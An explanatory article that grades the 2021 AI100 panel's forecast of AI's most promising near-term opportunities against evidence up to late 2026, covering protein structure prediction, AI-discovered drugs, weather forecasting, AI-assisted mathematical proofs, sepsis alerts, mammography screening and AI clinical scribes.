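# The AI100 2021 forecast of AI's most promising near-term opportunities, and how it fared

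## What the 2021 panel predicted

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project in which a panel of researchers assesses the state of AI and its effects on society every five years. Panels have reported in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out on 16 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In five pages, the panel answered the ninth of the report's standing questions, "What are the most promising opportunities for AI?" In this answer, known as SQ9, the panel forecast where AI would do good in the near term.

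### AI100 and its second panel

By AI100's own account, the project grew out of a study on the long-term future of AI that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz organised in 2008–09. The study's questions were too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the first panel's report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", which was about city life and covered eight areas of human activity. The AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford, also began within AI100 but is a separate publication.

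Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel of 17. He described it as almost half social scientists and half computer scientists, according to *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an announcement from Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100. The panel answered 14 questions. Two came from 2019 workshops on predictions about people and the use of AI in care. AI100's committee wrote the other twelve for later panels to answer again, which Horvitz justified by saying that it takes at least two points to define a line.

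### What AI could do in 2021

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. By predicting one word after another, such models could produce news stories, poems, fiction and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. The panel was still wary of them. They had beaten people on standard question-answering tests by exploiting accidental patterns in those tests, but they remained well below human level on questions that arise naturally. The panel wrote that using them well meant finding settings where "their incomplete mastery still provides value".

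AlphaFold, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The panel ranked AlphaFold's success in 2020 among the breakthroughs the field needed, and two of its makers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Progress was less even in other areas. Driverless cars ran in a few places with favorable roads and weather, such as Phoenix, Arizona, but had not made the rapid progress that people predicted in 2016. Companies sold tools for detecting eye disease, skin disease and cancer, and the big hospital record systems included warnings that a patient was getting worse, but overall use of AI in health care was still fairly low. Most kinds of robot were not yet used outside the laboratory. Making a mathematical discovery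 without human help was still an open challenge.

The panel also doubted that the methods of the 2010s would produce much more progress. In its answer to the twelfth question, AI100 reported that general-purpose learning methods were "running into limits" of computation, data and brittleness, and that the dominance of deep learning, the technique behind both GPT-3 and AlphaFold, might be ending. That view probably shaped SQ9, since most of the opportunities it lists involve bringing existing techniques to places that did not yet use them.

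### Helping people with a task, or doing it alone

AI100's *SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?* sorts these opportunities into two kinds. The larger is augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task. The other is autonomous systems, which carry out a task largely without human involvement.

The case for augmentation is that AI systems and people have complementary strengths. An AI system may be better at combining large amounts of data and making decisions within the well-understood parts of a problem, while a person may be better at seeing what the data mean, handling aims that are hard to quantify and thinking of actions outside the program's options. In one of the panel's examples, a program treats a blank field in a record as missing data, but a person may realise that the blank itself signals something important about one group of patients. In another, software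 lists possible treatments with their likely side effects, and the doctor and patient then work out which one suits the patient's life.

Augmentation has three parts.

**Drawing insights.** Here AI finds a pattern and a human expert interprets it. Chemists were using AI to choose which molecules were worth making in the laboratory, and energy companies were using it to find efficiencies. The panel also describes a method in which scientists train a model to predict very well and then study why it does. It credits this method with new understanding of disease and earthquakes. The evidence is uneven; for example, the footnote on chemistry and drug discovery cites a 2016 TechCrunch article about materials for OLED screens.

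**Assisting with decisions.** This is the longest part, and it holds four rather different uses:

- *Summarising* material too large or complex for a person to absorb, such as a cancer patient's records, contracts, patents or the news.
- *Forecasting*, which the panel also calls risk scoring. Examples are a warning that a patient may go into shock or that a machine is about to fail.
- *Saving time.* Small public offices receive more comments, complaints, corruption reports and requests for a public defender than their staff can read, and AI could sort them by urgency. Teaching software could give students a first hint and tell the teacher who is struggling.
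- *Matching people with what they need.* The panel's best example is the kidney exchange. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, while another patient has the same problem the other way round; an algorithm searches the whole pool for swaps that work.

**AI as assistant.** The last part covers basic help during a task. Travellers could already photograph a menu and read it in translation, software controlled some diabetics' blood glucose, and cars helped drivers stay in their lane. The panel thought AI might also help people without the expertise to mend a sink or cook a meal for a diabetic. It pictured this help as a better search that could, for instance, adapt a tutorial video to the viewer's own sink.

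The panel gives autonomous systems much less room, with only one paragraph of examples. It starts with AlphaFold and predicts "significantly more AI-based automation in chemistry and biology". It also describes software that was turning handwritten forms into database entries, starting to automate medical billing and helping to monitor wildlife. The panel thought that AI might go on to run parts of energy, logistics and city traffic, and it noted that the use of teaching software with no human teacher had risen during the pandemic. The paragraph ends with the boldest claim in SQ9, that AI would take over "many mundane and potentially dangerous tasks" in the near future. Driverless cars come up only under augmentation, where the panel notes that they had been slow to arrive and that ordinary cars were getting much better at assisting their drivers.

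### Three reservations

The panel attached conditions to these opportunities, the first of which concerned augmentation. If people and AI have complementary strengths, a team of both should beat either alone, but several recent studies had found that such teams often did no better than the AI by itself. The panel cited four, covering risk assessments, detecting deception, whether people benefit from models they can interpret, and how doctors choose antidepressants. Panel member Finale Doshi-Velez co-wrote the antidepressant study. The panel said researchers were developing better ways to combine people and AI, and that the opportunities would arrive "as this work matures". Users would have to understand a system's limits, and designers would have to understand the workplace, since a busy doctor may have no time at the bedside to check whether a recommendation is safe. The forecast for augmentation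 therefore depended on better design as much as on better AI, and later evidence from medicine bears directly on it.

The panel's second reservation was that, in most cases, the main obstacles to these applications were "not in the algorithms themselves" but in collecting suitable data and fitting the software into the organisations and routines around it. If a handwriting reader trained on printed letters fails on joined-up writing, for example, the fault on the panel's account is in the training data, and the same algorithm would cope if it had seen the right examples. The panel points out that Facebook, Google and Microsoft gave away their algorithms but kept their data to themselves, which suggests they thought the data was more valuable.

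This implies a prediction that better data and patient work on integration would unlock more uses than new algorithms would. It fits poorly with the panel's answer on deep learning, where the panel listed brittleness and "a lack of semantics" among the limits. Both look like faults of the method as well as of the data.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. Most AI systems that make decisions need a reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a score, and the system then looks for whatever scores highest. The panel's example is an AI controller for a wind farm. It should produce as much energy as possible and keep maintenance costs down, but also limit ecological damage and noise for the neighbours. The panel gives no formula, but a simple one brings out the problem:

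score = energy income − maintenance cost − *a* × ecological harm − *b* × noise

The first two terms are sums of money from the operator's accounts. The other two have no natural price, so somebody has to choose *a* and *b*. As an invented example for noise alone, suppose that in one hour at night the turbines can earn €600 after maintenance at full speed, or €540 at a slower, quieter setting. The controller will use the quiet setting only if its formula values an hour of quiet at more than €60. If the engineers leave noise out, *b* is zero and the turbines run at full speed every night. If they ask the people affected, the owner may value the quiet at €10 and the neighbours at €200. A plain average gives €105, so the turbines slow down. If the owner's answer counts three times as much, the average falls to €57.50 and the turbines run at full speed. Wind data can't settle which weighting is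 right, and a more powerful algorithm would only be better at maximising the chosen score.

Elsewhere, the 2021 report describes a case where this went wrong in practice. Optum, a health-services company, had an algorithm for finding patients who would benefit from extra care. Its designers left race out of the calculation but used a patient's future cost to the health system as a measure of how ill the patient was. Cost was a poor measure of need. Among patients with the same medical needs, care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less a year, according to the report, so the algorithm, though it worked as designed, rated them as healthier than they were.

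The panel's third reservation was that legal and financial worries about malpractice suits and compliance had kept AI out of much of health care, even where the technology worked. It concluded that achieving the benefits it described would require regulation that allowed safe innovation. It did not say how long such regulation would take or which countries it had in mind.

### One sentence on GPT-3

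The body of SQ9 has only one sentence on text generation, at the end of a paragraph on summarising. The panel suggests that summaries and chat programs could help to "break filter bubbles" by showing people a wider range of views. It then adds that "nascent progress in highly realistic (but currently not reliable or accurate) text generation", with GPT-3 as the example, "may also make these interactions more natural". A picture caption shows GPT-3's description of a toy that does not exist and probably could not, and lists grammar correction and creative writing as uses.

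The opportunities in SQ9 do not include programming or image-making, although the panel knew that AI could do both. Its answer to the second question described models that write fiction and code, alongside pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E had made from a written request. The panel probably judged text generators too unreliable to be of much use soon, which was a defensible reading of GPT-3 in 2021. The report's short summary of SQ9 does say that two related uses, summarisation and interactive chat, "have great potential".

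### How to score it

SQ9 is hard to mark right or wrong. It contains no probabilities, dates or thresholds. It says, for example, that research on summarising patient records "promises to one day help clinicians", without saying when. Many of its claims are only that AI "can" or "may" do something, which no later event could refute. Others describe the present. Kidney exchanges, for example, were already saving lives in 2021, so counting them as a successful forecast would credit the panel with predicting something it had only observed.

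Other writers have made predictions that can be clearly marked right or wrong. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the latest edition of an investor's annual review, lists predictions from earlier years that its makers later graded, including one that the chip company Nvidia would fail to acquire Arm, another chip designer. The AI100 panel's job was instead to assess the field and give guidance to governments, companies and researchers.

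It is fairer to grade the applications than the wording, by checking whether people came to use each one and whether good studies then found a benefit. SQ9 never defines "near term", but the design of AI100 suggests five years. Peter Stone, who chaired the committee behind the questions, said in Stanford HAI's announcement that he expected future panels to revisit them every five years. The next panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published on 10 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It concluded that few people had predicted where AI would be even five years ahead (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*), so any misses by the 2021 panel were not unusual.

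Four verdicts cover the possible results as of December 2026:

- **Borne out:** the application is in wide use and good studies show a benefit.
- **Partly borne out:** the application is in use, but its benefit is small, disputed or unmeasured, or its use is narrow.
- **Not borne out:** the application failed, or is still not in real use.
- **Not foreseen:** a major use of AI by 2026 that SQ9 leaves out or mentions only in passing.

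A prediction counts as only partly borne out if millions of people use the tool but nobody has measured its effects well. The panel gets no credit for predicting generative AI in general, because its sentence on GPT-3 was only a passing mention, but it can still get credit for what it wrote about summarising and chat.

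## Scientific discovery: from protein structures to AI-led research

In SQ9, the panel predicted that AI would help researchers draw insights from their data and that chemistry and biology would become much more automated. Its main example of automation was AlphaFold, which already worked in 2021, so its success up to then doesn't count as a correct forecast. The forecast's accuracy depends on what people did with AlphaFold afterwards and whether anything comparable followed.

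### AlphaFold after 2021

AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the protein's sequence of amino acids. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence alone determines the shape. Predicting the shape is hard because a typical protein could fold in far too many ways for a computer to try them all, as Manyika (2026) explains in *Introductory Notes*.

The 2020 version got around this by learning from two kinds of public data. One was the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited structures since 1971. It held about 170,000 structures at the time, nearly all determined through slow laboratory work. The other was a set of very large collections of protein sequences from many species. If two positions in a chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless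 the other changed too. AlphaFold combines such clues with what it has learned from known structures and gives each part of its prediction a confidence score.

DeepMind then released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all the proteins known to science. Experiments had produced about 200,000 structures in fifty years, according to conference notes in *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (Lynch, 2026). Manyika, a Google executive and so not a neutral observer, says more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used the predictions. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The forecast for structure prediction has clearly been borne out.

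In SQ9, the panel wrote that if AlphaFold failed on synthetic proteins, the fault would lie in its training on natural ones. Designed proteins, the subject of Baker's half of the prize, have turned out to be one of the areas where these methods do well. Baker's team works in the opposite direction from AlphaFold, starting with the job and looking for a protein to do it. Their program begins with amino acids at random positions and removes the randomness step by step until it has a plausible backbone that fits, say, one site on a virus. Manyika reports that the share of designs that bind their target in the laboratory rose by orders of magnitude. Designers also use AlphaFold as a filter, discarding any design that it does not predict will fold as intended. AlphaFold is less reliable at predicting how changing one amino acid alters a protein, so the panel's worry about unfamiliar cases has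 not gone away entirely.

### Was data really the bottleneck?

AlphaFold seems to strongly support the panel's view that a lack of good data holds AI back more than algorithms do. Few fields other than structural biology have half a century of results in one free archive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. DNA sequences are plentiful, but records of how cells respond when researchers alter the cells are scarce, and researchers still need to check models' predictions of those responses in the laboratory. Ecology lags partly because its data are sparse and lean towards well-studied species.

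But every research group had the same archive. In CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, the first AlphaFold scored below 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in 2018, and the second scored 87 in 2020. The archive grew far too little in those two years to explain the jump, and most of the improvement came from a redesigned network. Later work in biology also suggests that design matters. Stanford HAI describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that outperformed one with 40 billion.

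AlphaFold needed both the archive and a new algorithm. The panel was right about the archive but underrated the importance of the algorithm.

### Drugs

SQ9's only claim about drugs is that AI was helping chemists pick out molecules worth making. The footnote cites a 2016 story about materials for display screens, so the panel gave no evidence that the method worked for medicines, though there is better evidence now.

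The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug on 71 patients for 12 weeks, comparing three dosing schedules with a placebo. The trial was mainly meant to check safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo, and the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

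The result that drew attention was a secondary one, the amount of air a patient can force out after a deep breath:

| Group | Patients | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98 ml | +11 to +186 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20 ml | −116 to +76 ml |

A gain in lung capacity is encouraging because the disease normally reduces it. But the groups are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the drug's true effect could be much smaller than the averages suggest. The drug needs larger and longer trials.

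Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, has gone further. In late 2025 it succeeded in phase 3, the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, with machine learning in support, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025. Rentosertib then had too much testing left to realistically win approval by December 2026, and approval of zasocitinib would not settle how much credit AI deserved.

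The claim about drug discovery has proved partly right. Drug companies use AI to choose molecules, but nobody has yet shown that this gives patients better medicines or gets medicines to them sooner. AI can shorten the early work, but Stanford HAI notes that the clinical trials that follow are still expensive and take years.

### Hurricanes

AI has a much clearer record in weather forecasting. SQ9 does not include weather among the things the panel expected AI to forecast, although the general method of training a model to predict very well applies there too.

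Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics, starting from measurements of the atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next, and applies that step repeatedly to make a forecast. Training takes a lot of computing, but the trained model is fast. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already runs AI models as part of its regular service.

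The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day helps towns decide whether to evacuate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model was up to 30% more accurate on a storm's path at five days and about as accurate on its strength. These results cover only part of one season, and the center's human forecasters still issue the official forecast.

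By the definitions used here, the panel did not foresee AI weather forecasting. Predicting it would have been an easy success, since it is in use and has a measured benefit.

It also shows that models struggle with cases unlike their training data, a limit the panel did foresee. According to Stanford HAI, AI has made less progress on climate than on weather because the climate decades from now will fall outside any existing record.

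### Insight, automation and the AI Index

About 80,150 natural science publications involved AI in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Stanford HAI puts the share of publications involving AI at 8.8% in earth science, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences, all up from below 1% in 2010. These figures measure how widely researchers use or discuss AI, not how much they have learned from it.

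The panel gave thin evidence that experts gain understanding by studying good models. Its footnote for new understanding of disease cites a study in which a network learned to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. There are better examples now. Lynch reports that researchers at a Stanford conference in May 2026 described interpreting models to find out how stretches of DNA control genes. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist there, said that human understanding was essential for debugging models because biological data are messy and biased.

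Still, the biggest gains so far have come from using the predictions directly. Biologists can use AlphaFold structures, and forecasters can use predicted storm tracks, without knowing how the models produced them. The claim about drawing insights has proved partly correct.

Automation has gone further than the panel's examples. James Zou of Stanford built a "Virtual Lab" in which several AI agents hold meetings, propose ideas and design experiments. He used it to design molecules that would bind to new Covid variants, and it produced candidates within days. His laboratory made them, and he reported that they bound better than earlier human designs. Another Stanford researcher, Brian Hie, used a model of DNA to design 16 previously unknown viruses that kill bacteria.

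These striking results remain exceptions. Stanford HAI counts only a handful of multi-agent AI systems that have produced findings later confirmed by laboratory experiments. Those findings include new proteins, two possible targets for cancer drugs and five new porous materials. The forecast of more automation in chemistry and biology has therefore also proved partly correct, with structure prediction far ahead of the rest.

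Stanford HAI also reports low scores for AI agents on whole research tasks. Agents scored less than 20% on reproducing astrophysics papers and about 17% on realistic problems in biological data analysis. On questions that required combining evidence from several papers, the best agent scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs. These scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in December 2026 because they come from older models. The biology result came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, and the 38.8% came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025.

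The report is out of date on mathematics. It describes long-standing conjectures by Paul Erdős as "well beyond current capabilities". In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of one of them, the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) mentions this disproof along with ten more results on open problems.

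### Mathematics

SQ9 does not mention mathematics. The panel discussed it in another answer, AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, which lists mathematical discovery among the challenges that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy set in 1988 and nobody had yet met. According to a footnote, a computer would have to produce a new and interesting conjecture and then prove it in a way that people understand. The same answer describes a separate challenge to build, by 2050, an "AI Scientist" able to make some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize on its own.

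On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. They included the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 unsolved problems. These were roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems the model had tried, and results took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

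The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Human referees would need a very long time to check 722 papers for such errors. The alternative is to write the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

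Even then, the check covers only the code, so a written argument released with a valid Lean proof may remain unverified. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November, had no written version to disagree with. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number *x*. Riemann stated his idea in terms of a related function, but it amounts to a tight limit on how wrong that estimate can be. For all but small values of *x*,

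error < (√*x* × ln *x*) ÷ 25

where ln is the natural logarithm. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes. The limit there is about 1.1 million, and the estimate is in fact off by only 38,263. Computers had confirmed many such cases, but only a proof could show that the limit holds for numbers of any size.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how they did it:

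1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists had examined it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

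Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft, but according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in only about eight hours.

This is far from the panel's picture of experts interpreting a model's patterns. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, so people chose the problems and the model did nearly everything else. The Riemann proof was closer to augmentation. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*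 (2026). But people have yet to interpret even this proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years, as Torres reports.

The Riemann proof does not complete the challenge as worded in the 2021 footnote, because a person made the conjecture and people cannot yet follow the proof. This reflects how the panel imagined success more than how much AI has achieved. The panel did not foresee AI in mathematics, which is the largest omission from SQ9 in the sciences.

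Progress in mathematics is also evidence against the panel's emphasis on data. Mathematicians had been publishing their work for centuries, and the big change between 2021 and 2026 was in what models could do with it. Fast checking probably helped too. Volunteers confirmed a 17-million-line proof in about a day, whereas Insilico's trial needed 12 weeks of treatment to produce an uncertain answer about one drug.

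## Medicine: warnings, screening and clinical notes

SQ9 takes more of its examples from medicine than from any other field, and testing in medicine is normally slow. A program can predict an illness accurately and still fail to help patients if the warning comes too late or nobody acts on it. The best evidence therefore comes from trials that compare patients whose doctors had the tool with patients whose doctors did not. Four of the panel's examples now have a track record: warning that a patient is getting worse, reading medical images, summarizing patient records, and helping decide who needs to see a doctor.

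### Sepsis alerts

The panel's example of an early warning was an alert that a patient is about to go into shock. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

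The most widely used alerts in the US come from Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the program uses a patient's record, including age, diagnoses, blood pressure, laboratory results, medicines and nurses' observations, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The program's first version, from 2018, gave each item a fixed weight and combined them. The second, from 2022, uses a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

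Hundreds of hospitals had the first version of Epic's sepsis model before outsiders tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who did not, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases despite raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

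Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, so the model, which even used antibiotic orders as an input, learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found that this version ranked such pairs correctly 82% to 92% of the time. But sepsis is rare enough that even a good score produces mostly false alarms. In the Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. A threshold that caught 60% of them flagged about 25 patients with sepsis and roughly 163 without it, so only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis.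 Because the program recalculates the score all day, staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

False alarms take up clinicians' attention. Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that staff turn off alerts from many such programs "without even acknowledging" them. The panel had worried that busy clinicians would have no time to check a recommendation, and in this case the recommendation is usually wrong.

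A rival system, TREWS, has better reported results. Its makers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and studied those with sepsis whom the system had flagged. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. But the comparison was not randomized, and a doctor who confirms quickly may work in a quieter department or have a more obvious case, either of which could affect survival. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine live tests of AI tools for doctors and found four that reported fewer deaths, three of them not randomized.

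Three large trials of hospital alerts published in 2025 randomized by ward or department and reached different results:

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With alerts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four children's emergency departments | 1,331 | Antibiotic and fluids within an hour | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| SCREEN, five Saudi hospitals | 60,055 | Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CONCERN, 74 hospital units | about 60,000 | Death in hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |

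*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning predictions and found no benefit, but staff liked the alerts and the departments were still using them six months later.

SCREEN used no machine learning. An alert appeared when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Raw death rates were almost the same with and without alerts. But wards switched the alerts on one after another during the pandemic, so the patients with alerts included more Covid cases. After adjusting for time period and differences between wards, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* warns that this result depends heavily on the adjustment. More patients in the alert group also started dialysis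 or similar kidney treatment.

CONCERN has the best result, which NEJM Journal Watch puts at one death avoided for every 250 patients. It covers any sudden decline, not only sepsis. According to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the program looks for patterns in how nurses keep their notes, because nurses who are worried about a patient check and record more. This is close to what the panel meant by complementary strengths, although the nurses make the judgement and the software only passes it on to the rest of the team.

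How a hospital handles the alert seems to matter at least as much as the score. Even Epic's poor first model sped up treatment in a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients at one hospital, where the warning also went to a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced another Epic score. The hospitals had also trained staff and set up automatic calls to emergency teams, and a before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the score.

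The forecast for early warning was partly right. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used Epic's second version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first. Evidence that such alerts save lives is much patchier than their use suggests.

### Mammograms

The evidence on medical images is stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

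Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, at about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, ecancer reported in January 2026.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers does not by itself prove a benefit. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers, which are found between screenings, as their main outcome. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer of these. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a drop of 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the drop could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI did not raise the number by more than 20%, and it succeeded. Reassuringly, screening with AI also caught a larger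 share of invasive cancers, an improvement the trial did not find for the earliest, non-invasive kind.

Mammography suits AI better than sepsis does. The program judges a single image, and its warning goes to a specialist who is already examining that image. Heart tracings are similar. In a randomized trial of 22,641 US patients that Taj and colleagues reviewed, AI flagged tracings that suggested a weak heart, and doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without the AI.

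The panel's example in SQ9, however, was a smartphone that could diagnose common diseases from pathology samples in places without trained pathologists, and a footnote cites a malaria project in Uganda. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan. The forecast for image reading is therefore partly borne out. AI has a well-measured benefit where it helps specialists, but that is not evidence that it can replace them where there are none.

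### Notes that draft themselves

SQ9 expressed the hope that summaries would one day show doctors the most important facts in a long patient record. The first summarising tool that doctors took up, the AI scribe, instead condenses the conversation during a visit into a clinical note, which makes the patient's record longer. The scribe records the conversation, turns the speech into text and uses a language model to draft the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs.

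*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, treats two randomized trials as the best evidence. In one of them, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. On a 400-point scale of how demanding the work felt, scores fell by 39.9 points with Microsoft's DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, and exhaustion fell too. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the relief could have come from expecting it.

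The time savings were smaller. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while those using DAX Copilot showed no clear difference. Doctors using either tool said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. This is based on their impressions rather than a check of notes against recordings, so the true error rate could be higher if tired doctors sign drafts without reading them closely.

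Less rigorous studies make scribes look better. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but had no comparison group. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that paperwork fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the time in simulated visits, but the visits did not become significantly shorter, partly because doctors had to check and edit the drafts. The pooled estimates in the 2026 meta-analysis, for both burnout and time, were compatible with no benefit in a new setting.

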